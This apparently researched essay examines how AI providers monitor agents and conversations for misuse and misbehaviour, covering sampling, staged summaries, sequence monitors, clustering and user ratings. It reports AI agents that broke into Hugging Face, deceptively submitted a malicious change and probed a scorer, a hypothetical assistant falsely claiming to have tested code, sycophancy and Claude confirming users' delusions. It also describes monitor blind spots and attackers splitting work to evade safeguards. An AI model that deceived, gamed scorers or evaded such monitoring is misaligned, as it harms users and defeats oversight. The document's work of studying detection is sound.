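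Sampling separate calls is even worse when the harm depends on a combination of actions. If a provider independently samples one call in 1,000, and an analyst needs to see two particular calls to recognise the danger, the sample will include both one time in a million. Sampling whole sessions at the same rate will include both one time in 1,000. The disadvantage disappears if the later call's context includes the earlier call, but agents that divide the work may not share a conversation history.

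Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it can't reconstruct the sequence of actions an agent took. It can do this for Claude Code, which is its own product, and its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions relied on this. However, Claude Code is mostly for software work, so studying it reveals little about agents that handle medical records or trade cryptocurrency.

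An agent's effects on the outside world are also hidden. Anthropic could see that Claude had ordered financial trades, but could not tell whether anyone executed them. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Claude could also mistake a harmful action for a harmless one. In the invented session, it could rate call 287 as harmless because the call looks like work on a test database.

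Finally, this was a research run, so Anthropic removed clusters with too few customers or too few distinct tool calls.

### Summarising a long session in stages

Another approach is to keep the session whole and summarise it in stages. A model first summarises short stretches of the transcript, and then it or another model summarises those summaries. The same process can be extended from single sessions to groups of sessions. It suits agents that click through websites or write code for hours.

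In the invented session, a provider could split the 400 calls into 20 blocks of 20 and summarise each block. The deletion would then be one of only 20 actions in its block, so that block's summary would be more likely to mention it. But the model would then have to combine the 20 summaries, and it may again omit the deletion as routine. If each stage had an 80% chance of keeping the deletion, it would appear in the final summary 64% of the time. With a third stage, that would fall to 51%.

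Splitting the transcript can also separate an action from the evidence that it was harmful. The agent might have seen at call 40 that the database was live, and deleted the orders at call 287. A model that reads only the later block has no reason to flag the deletion. If the summary of the earlier block leaves out the database's address, the next stage can't link the deletion to the live database either.

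METR's investigation gives rare evidence of how well models summarise complicated agent sessions. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). That was far too much to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, often with each agent directing others, and read selected extracts themselves.

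METR found these analysing agents often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

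METR also couldn't rule out that the analysing agents misled it on purpose, although it saw no sign of this. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, so METR was partly relying on a model to describe misconduct by other copies of itself.

Safety filters can also hinder investigations. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. METR encountered similar filters until OpenAI turned them off for the investigation.

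This kind of analysis is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, compared with an estimated twentieth of a cent per conversation for Clio. METR's figure includes experiments and repeated analyses, so a routine summary would cost far less. But a provider could hardly afford to examine every customer's session as closely as METR examined these. Even with this much effort, the two reports differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

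### Monitoring sequences of actions

After the attack, OpenAI greatly expanded a system that checks what agents do as they work, instead of summarising it afterwards. According to its technical report, the monitors examine a model's available reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of misconduct, such as deception, stealing data or getting around security. OpenAI had previously used similar monitoring mainly for employees' coding agents rather than for research tests like ExploitGym. It now aims to cover all internal use of models with access to tools.

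A sequence of actions can reveal harm that no single action shows. Reading a database's address is normal, and so is deleting old test records. But a monitor that sees both steps can notice that the address belongs to the live system rather than a test one.

Under the expanded system, OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule could have led staff to pause the test on 27 June, when they let it continue despite a correct alert.

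OpenAI claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI had already studied this attack in detail, and it says hindsight helped it get better at finding this kind of behaviour. Its report gives no recall for new kinds of misconduct and no false-positive rate.

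OpenAI offers customers a related safeguard in Codex, its coding agent. When the agent tries to take an action that requires extra permission, another model reviews the action and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It can prevent harm instead of just recording it, but it doesn't check actions the agent already has permission to take. If the developer in the invented session had given the agent full access to the database, call 287 would have gone through without review.

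Monitoring a sequence also requires having all of it in one place. OpenAI can do this in its own tests, where it runs every agent and stores every transcript. It is much harder when a customer's software divides a job among several agents or uses models from different companies, because each provider sees only the requests it receives. Even the entire sequence shows only the agent's side. If nothing in the transcript indicates that the shop's database is live, the monitor has no more basis than the agent for stopping the deletion.

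## Can misuse spread over many accounts and requests be found?

People who misuse a model can divide their work, as agents do. A spammer may open hundreds of accounts and send a few requests from each, and someone developing a weapon may ask a long series of ordinary engineering questions. Clustering can expose the spammer because the requests resemble each other, but it does little to expose the weapon developer, whose requests may have no subject in common. To find that kind of misuse, a provider has to work out which requests belong together and judge them as a whole.

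### Many accounts with similar requests

In one safety run, Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues report that none of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together, and removed them.

In another large cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to involve Claude in sexually explicit role-play. Each of these conversations broke the rules. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single such violation, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Several of the networks Clio found varied their format enough to defeat a simple search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their requests because it compares meanings.

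These networks were easier to find because they were large. By the estimate for rare behaviours, a run with 10,000 clusters gives a campaign its own cluster only if the campaign accounts for about 1 in 10,000 conversations. This is why Tamkin and colleagues keep their number of clusters secret. The secrecy is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how large a network must be before Clio is likely to separate it from ordinary traffic.

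A sample of conversations can miss a small campaign even if its requests are nearly identical. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to write fake political news. A program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which comes to about 100 batches, or three or four per account. If each batch was one conversation and the campaign had no others, a 1% sample of all conversations would contain one of them on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

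Similar requests don't prove coordination either. If 500 students have the same homework, they will ask similar questions without having met. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, so a cluster of such requests could easily include honest marketing.

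Clustering can also group a campaign's conversations correctly without revealing the harm. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible from inside any exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character. An analyst would probably have seen a large cluster of companionship role-play, which many legitimate apps also produce.

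### A harmful project made of ordinary requests

If someone divided a harmful project into 80 requests about programming, suppliers, translation and other subjects, Clio would group each request with others on the same subject. In a cluster of 100, about 99 requests would come from people doing similar work for harmless reasons, and the cluster's title would accurately describe that work.

The remedies for rare behaviour don't help much here. More clusters can separate out a small group of similar conversations, but these 80 aren't similar. Removing the aggregation threshold doesn't help because their clusters are already large enough to pass it. A filter for worrying conversations may miss all 80.

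A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau came close to this pattern. The manager used Claude to look for magnetometers, solar cells for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrews, probably for customers in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to spot because each request for a price, tender document or supplier search looks ordinary. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A provider that noticed one of those briefings could then review the rest of the account.

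A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed their full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group while investigating suspected weapons development and banned its accounts.

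In another case, an Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 separate organisations to develop spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller tasks, and the two sets of requests may have differed in other ways. The case suggests that checking requests one at a time works less well when a project is split up, but it doesn't show how much less.

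### How much evidence linking adds

Requests that are almost uninformative individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose 12% of attackers' requests are of a certain kind, compared with 10% of ordinary users' requests. By Bayes' rule, one request of this kind multiplies the odds that its sender is an attacker by 12/10, or 1.2, and n independent requests of this kind from the same person multiply the odds by 1.2^n.

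The table assumes that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker.

| Linked requests | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 8.3% |
| 80 | 2.2 million | 96% |

After one request, the provider has learned almost nothing. After 50, about 11 out of 12 users with such a history would still be innocent, so the history would justify a closer look but not a ban. After 80, only about one in 23 would be innocent. But if the provider saw the same 80 requests as coming from eight unrelated accounts, ten from each, it would estimate only a 1 in 16,000 chance that any given account was being misused.

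These figures depend heavily on the requests being independent, and real requests usually aren't. A network engineer who asks how to scan a network for open connections will probably ask several follow-up questions, and so will an attacker, so the follow-ups add little evidence after the first question. If requests come in groups of five and only the first in each group adds any evidence, 50 requests count as ten, and the estimate falls from 8.3% to 1 in 16,000. Eighty requests count as 16, and the estimate falls from 96% to about 1 in 5,400.

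Requests are sometimes more suspicious together than separately. Many buyers ask about export rules, and many prefer not to name their customer to a supplier, but an honest buyer has less reason to do both for the same order. Multiplying the separate ratios for each request would understate this evidence. A provider would have to estimate how often attackers and ordinary users make the combination of requests, which is difficult with few confirmed attackers.

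Small errors in the ratio also accumulate. If the true ratio is 1.1 instead of 1.2, then 80 independent requests multiply the odds by about 2,000, and the chance that the user is an attacker is 2%, not 96%. Providers are unlikely to know the ratio precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the calculation is more useful for deciding which accounts to review first than for deciding whom to ban.

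The provider also has to count the requests that aren't suspicious. In the example, these make up 88% of attackers' requests and 90% of ordinary users' requests, so each one slightly lowers the odds that the user is an attacker. Suppose someone has sent 500 requests and 50 are suspicious, which is the 10% we would expect from an ordinary user. Counting only those 50 would multiply the odds by 9,100, so a monitor that ignored the rest would end up wrongly flagging ordinary users who send many requests. All 500 requests together reduce the odds to about 0.37 times their starting value.

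### Which requests belong together?

A provider can link requests by account, but one account may serve many people. Anthropic found that a reseller had used one account to give more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A provider that combined the evidence from all the account's messages would be judging these customers as a single person.

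Stolen access causes a similar problem. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Reviewing the whole account could dilute the signs of an attack or make reviewers suspect the victim.

One group can also have many accounts, most of which may look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Without evidence from outside the conversations, such as shared payment details or internet addresses, nothing in those eight accounts would have linked them to the ninth.

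Anthropic's accusations against Chinese AI companies involve the largest account networks. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents them as allegations, and the public can't check them against the underlying records. Most of the accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic objects when a company does this secretly and on a large scale.

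Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. The requests came through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account sent an average of fewer than six a day, and an ordinary user could easily send that many. The requests came from many different customers, so they would not necessarily share a subject. Clustering by task would have scattered them among everyone else's requests, so a provider would need to find the connection in the accounts.

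The operation that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was much more conspicuous. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, and every request contained the same instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning. A search for repeated text could find such a campaign without clustering by meaning. But when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, so even a correctly identified network doesn't always belong to a single customer.

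Sometimes the evidence that connects the parts of an operation is outside the provider's records. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that used a single Claude account. The sites shared hosting, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. In the dating-app case, the studio used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies, so no AI provider had the whole operation in its logs. A provider also can't link requests if it hasn't stored them, or if only the customer can read the logs.

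### Campaigns in threat reports

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which AI agents carried out attacks autonomously. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says this method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. In many of these operations, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, but left much of the work in between to the agents.

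The table compares several operations from the 2026 report.

| Operation | Scale | Claude accounts | First lead that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation attributed to Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first pool | None |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 29 | Internal investigations |
| Surveillance by two Iranian units | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year | 16 | None |
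| Fake news sites run from France | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 1 | Investigations into influence operations in the region |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | 1 | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner |
| Political tweets in Kenya | Batches of 50 | 1 | Tip from OpenAI |
| Platform for virus researchers | Dozens of researchers | Not given | A blocked request |

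The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of an operation. The French agency used one account to produce thousands of articles in about 20 languages, so a rule that flagged only large groups of accounts would miss it. The person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce far less, and would escape a rule that flagged only very busy accounts.

The virus research case shows how a single alert can lead to a network of accounts. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus to make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic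 doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic has also searched by institution instead of by topic. It examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both good and harm. This kind of search can link requests on very different subjects, but it depends on knowing who users work for, and it exposes many harmless researchers to scrutiny.

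Anthropic says on its page *Threat Intelligence* that its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. It doesn't say in the 2026 report what led it to most of the operations, and for about ten others it credits only "internal investigations" or "internal detections". Either phrase could refer to a cluster, a classifier or an observant employee, so we can't use these cases to measure how much clustering contributes. The networks in the Clio paper are better evidence for that, because Tamkin and colleagues say directly that Clio found them.

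### Why detected cases can't show how many were missed

Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and that they aren't typical misuse. Its broader figures also don't show how much misuse it missed. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of another Anthropic report, gives a total of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That total would be the same whether Anthropic missed another 832 such accounts (a recall of 50%) or 8,320 (a recall of 9%).

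Careless people are probably also overrepresented among the detected cases. The operator in Bangladesh named the program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location from Anthropic's access controls, then repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for. When discussing biological misuse, Anthropic treats open malicious intent as a frequent sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. It builds new detection methods from the cases it catches. These should help it recognise the same people when they return, but may work less well against someone who never made the same mistakes.

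The outside tips are direct evidence of missed cases. Anthropic says it identified the operations in Kenya and the Central African Republic only after other organisations had alerted it. Two examples are too few to calculate a rate, but a fuller record of such tips would allow a rough estimate of recall. If outside investigators discovered 20 networks without the provider's help, and the provider had already caught 12 of them, its recall for that kind of network would be about 60%. Recall for misuse in general would probably be lower, because propaganda has to appear in public to work, and outsiders are far less likely to discover someone who quietly uses a model to develop a weapon.

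## Can misbehaviour be found if users do not notice it?

Outsiders sometimes expose misuse such as propaganda and fraud because its results are visible. When a model misbehaves in an ordinary conversation, usually only the user can object. But a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject can't easily tell whether the answer is wrong, and one who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain.

Aggregate analysis can miss misbehaviour that users do not notice. If analysts group conversations by what users asked for, good and bad answers to the same question end up in the same cluster. If they group them by what the model did, the system has to detect the misbehaviour from the transcript, which may contain no sign of it.

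### Request facets and conduct facets

A request facet describes what the user wants, and a conduct facet describes what the model does, such as whether it expresses uncertainty.

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can take two particular medicines together, and the model gives 50 of them a dangerous answer. A request facet gives all 1,000 conversations nearly the same summary, so they join a cluster with a title such as "Answer questions about medicine interactions". The cluster would look the same if the model had given 500 dangerous answers. Making more clusters or removing the aggregation threshold wouldn't separate the 50, because nothing in their summaries sets them apart.

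With a conduct facet, a second model reads each transcript and judges what the assistant did. It may detect a problem because the user objected or the assistant contradicted itself. Without such signs, it needs the right answer to detect a mistake, and it may not have it, especially if the two models were trained on similar data and make the same mistake. If the user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer and the second model also accepts it, the conversation looks successful.

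### A false claim of having tested code

Suppose the owner of a subscription business that opened in 2025 asks an assistant for a function that calculates when a membership expires, one year after the customer joins. The assistant writes code that keeps the day and month and adds one to the year. It tells the owner it tested the code on several dates, including some in leap years, but it never ran anything.

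The code works for every date except 29 February, when it stops with an error because the following year has no such day. The owner tries it with today's date, gets the right answer and thanks the assistant. The fault will first matter on 29 February 2028, and by then the provider may well have deleted the conversation.

The table shows how this conversation could look under four different facets.

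| Question put to the conversation | Likely answer | Likely cluster title |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user want? | A function that calculates membership expiry dates | Write date-handling code for business software |
| Was the user satisfied? | Yes, the code worked and the user thanked the assistant | Users satisfied with working code |
| How did the assistant check its work? | It tested the function on several dates, including leap years | Assistant tests code before delivering it |
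| Did the assistant claim to have run code without doing so? | Yes, it reported tests, but the transcript contains none | False claims of testing code |

The third question produces the worst result, even though it is about conduct. The summarising model repeats the assistant's claim, so the analysis counts a lie as an example of careful work.

The fourth question exposes the lie if the stored transcript includes tool calls. If the provider kept only the messages, a real test and an invented one would look the same. In a long agent session, the judge would also have to search hundreds of calls for the test.

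A judge could still miss a smaller lie. If the assistant had run the function on five ordinary dates and then claimed to have tested leap years, the judge would have to compare the claim with the dates in the tool call to catch the lie. If the assistant had reported its five tests honestly, there would be no false claim to find, but the code would still fail on 29 February. Someone would have to run it with that date to discover the failure.

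### User approval and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

Chatbots usually let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the reply had no problems.

An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

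Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

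The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. The update had also added thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI was therefore using approval both to train the model and to test it, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on such a test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

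OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. That was quick, but the change was obvious and OpenAI was watching early use closely. Similar behaviour that appeared in only one conversation in 10,000 might have continued for much longer.

A request facet would have helped little that weekend, because the update changed the model's answers, not the users' questions. It might have helped earlier by showing how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it hadn't fully recognised. A conduct facet could have measured how often the old and new versions endorsed users' doubts or anger, but someone would have had to choose to measure that.

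Early results from the Oxford laboratory in Anthropic's 2026 pilot also suggest that users' reactions can be a poor guide to how well an assistant behaved. Anthropic reports that users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and to push back where Claude refused or disagreed. These are only correlations, and some of the refusals may have been mistakes. But an assistant that correctly tells someone their business plan won't work may well get a worse reaction than one that praises the plan.

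User ratings can also lead reviewers to the wrong conversations. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all rated conversations, but to 85% of those with a particular harmful behaviour. The behaviour is then only three quarters as common in thumbs-down conversations as in all rated conversations (15% divided by 20%), so a reviewer looking for it would do better to pick rated conversations at random than to read only those with a thumbs-down.

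### Three faults that users noticed

Even when users do notice a problem, privacy rules can make it hard to investigate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three technical faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.
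- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- Another change the same week exposed a fault that could make the system discard the most probable next word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, but the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform.

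Privacy controls were one reason for the delay. They limit how and when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic says this kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults, but doesn't estimate how much time this added to the delay. It also attributes the delay to its evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and to the faults producing different symptoms on different platforms.

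Because of the exception for feedback, engineers can most easily read conversations in which users reacted to something. If a misrouted request produced a subtly wrong answer and the user accepted it without comment, engineers would have had no complaint to investigate and less access to the conversation.

Aggregate analysis doesn't require anyone to read conversations, but an overall average could easily have hidden the routing error. Suppose Claude normally makes a mistake in 10% of conversations and misrouting doubles this to 20%. If misrouting affects 0.8% of conversations, the overall rate rises only to 10.08%. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the rate typically varies by about 0.06 percentage points by chance, so nobody could be confident that the underlying rate had changed. If misrouting affects 16% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 11.6%, which is easy to detect.

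An analyst who grouped the same sample by server would find the problem much sooner. About 2,000 of the conversations would have gone to the wrong servers, and around 400 of those would contain mistakes instead of the expected 200. The analyst would have to think of comparing servers, but wouldn't need to read any conversations. A program can also search for stray Thai characters without showing the conversations to staff. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

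### How many failures are silent?

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, classes 53% of verifiable public AI incidents as "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert went off and someone discovered the incident through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. The figure doesn't estimate how often users fail to notice a problem, because an incident that a user complained about can still count as silent.

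Users may therefore have noticed many of the silent incidents. For example, developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that its behaviour had changed without announcement, and discussed it on a forum about a week after the change began. Bajaj counts this incident as silent because no alert had detected it.

Bajaj collected 50 incidents, of which 14 are composites based on anonymised company failures. The other 36 come from court documents, regulators, academic papers, company reports and the press, and Bajaj coded 19 of them (53%) as silent. Five of those 19 are failures of evaluation systems, which are silent by definition in Bajaj's scheme. Without that category, the figure is 14 out of 31, or 45%.

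The coding also seems inconsistent. In one place, Bajaj describes silent incidents as discovered weeks to months later. But the 13 safety and compliance incidents have a median detection time of 72 hours, so people discovered at least seven of them within three days. Only five of the 13 weren't silent, so at least two of those seven were silent.

Bajaj had an engineer at Meta independently code 20 of the incidents, and the two agreed on every one. But the engineer coded only the type of failure, such as an infrastructure fault or a breach of safety rules, so their agreement isn't evidence that a second person would have classed the same incidents as silent.

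The largest problem is that incidents entered the collection only if someone discovered and publicised them, so failures that nobody noticed are missing. Small failures that an alert caught immediately are probably also underrepresented, because they rarely reach a court or a newspaper. These missing cases bias the estimate in opposite directions, so we can't tell whether the true share is above or below 53%. The collection also includes incidents that didn't involve language models, such as the accounting errors in the UK Post Office's Horizon system and a fault in a Waymo self-driving car.

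In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had accepted them as real, so a summary of the conversation would probably have described successful legal research. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow this. An analyst would have needed a legal database to recognise the first error and the airline's rules to recognise the second.

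Bajaj also distinguishes failures that an available but unused check would detect from failures that none of the available signals can reveal. The invented software test could be either, depending on what the provider stores. The provider could detect the lie by checking stored tool calls, but not from messages alone.

### Finding misbehaviour that users like

Aggregate analysis can find misbehaviour even when users don't object to it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be disempowering its users. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

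The researchers couldn't see what happened after a conversation or what a user's real values were, so they mainly measured the *potential* for these harms. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of harm. A severe rating for false beliefs, for example, meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. The team also had Claude describe the behaviour it had found, and clustered these descriptions with k-means.

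In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level.

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions and actions handed to Claude | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rate of severe cases involving false beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

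In one cluster, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, Claude wrote romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one, and users then asked for the next. These users were getting what they had asked for, so few would have reported a problem.

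Sharma and colleagues applied the same harm ratings to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with user feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often because they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

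People who leave ratings may differ from other users. A rating also applies to a whole conversation, so we can't tell which reply someone liked. We also don't know whether the same people would have preferred a more careful answer. Still, if users had generally recognised and disliked this behaviour, their ratings should have been lower.

The study succeeded because the team checked every conversation for a specific kind of conduct. A request facet could only have suggested where to look. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, but even that was only about 8%. An analyst who saw a cluster titled "Give relationship advice" would have no reason to suspect the problem.

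Clustering the results also helped check the classifier. Sharma and colleagues were looking for users who treated Claude as an authority, and some did call it "Master". But the clusters also contained conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master", which the classifier had flagged by mistake.

Training doesn't necessarily remove this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Although the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it didn't consistently score disempowering ones lower.

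The prevalence figures are less certain than they look in the table. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with a person's on only 50 conversations, with seven ratings for each. Claude chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But there are only four levels, and a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The initial filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for harm or for a related risk, such as emotional dependence. The team warns against treating the results as precise estimates.

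The classifier may also be better at recognising flattery than falsehood. Among conversations that could create false beliefs, the most common mechanism was excessive agreement with the user, while outright invention was rare. Claude may invent things less often than it flatters people. But the classifier can recognise "CONFIRMED" as excessive agreement in a conversation about secret surveillance without outside information, whereas an invented statistic in a calm paragraph shows few signs of being false. The classifier was also closely related to the models that wrote most of the replies, so it may have accepted some of the same falsehoods as true.

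In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't explain why. Claude's behaviour may have become worse, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so users submitted less feedback about mistakes and other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample.

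### Evidence from outside the conversation

A transcript often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the model's behaviour was harmful. Claude might be right to agree that a user's partner is manipulative, even though it has heard only one side. Someone who says that a colleague is stalking them may be delusional or may need the police. The judge reads the same account as Claude and has no other source.

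The consequences are just as hard to see. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because a user had to reveal what happened in the same conversation to be counted. Someone who lost a friend over a message that Claude wrote and never mentioned it would not be counted. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it would have missed a user who complained in a new conversation the next day.

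A provider could fill part of this gap by surveying users a week later to ask whether they had sent the message and whether they regretted it. This would work less well for false beliefs, because people who still hold them would probably report that Claude had helped. Users who reply may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, research that follows users over several conversations, and randomised trials.

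A randomised trial can detect harm that participants don't notice, because researchers compare groups instead of asking people what the AI did to them. Sharma and colleagues cite two such trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that sustained conversations with AI had no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. These studies help explain how a behaviour affects people, but don't show how often it occurs in a provider's traffic.

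METR has made one direct comparison with outside data. It is using Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and it checked such estimates against the times developers had needed in an earlier study. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. This is encouraging, but estimates that were always twice the real times would also be perfectly correlated with them. The comparison is also weak evidence of whether Claude can recognise a false claim, because it only tested estimates of time.

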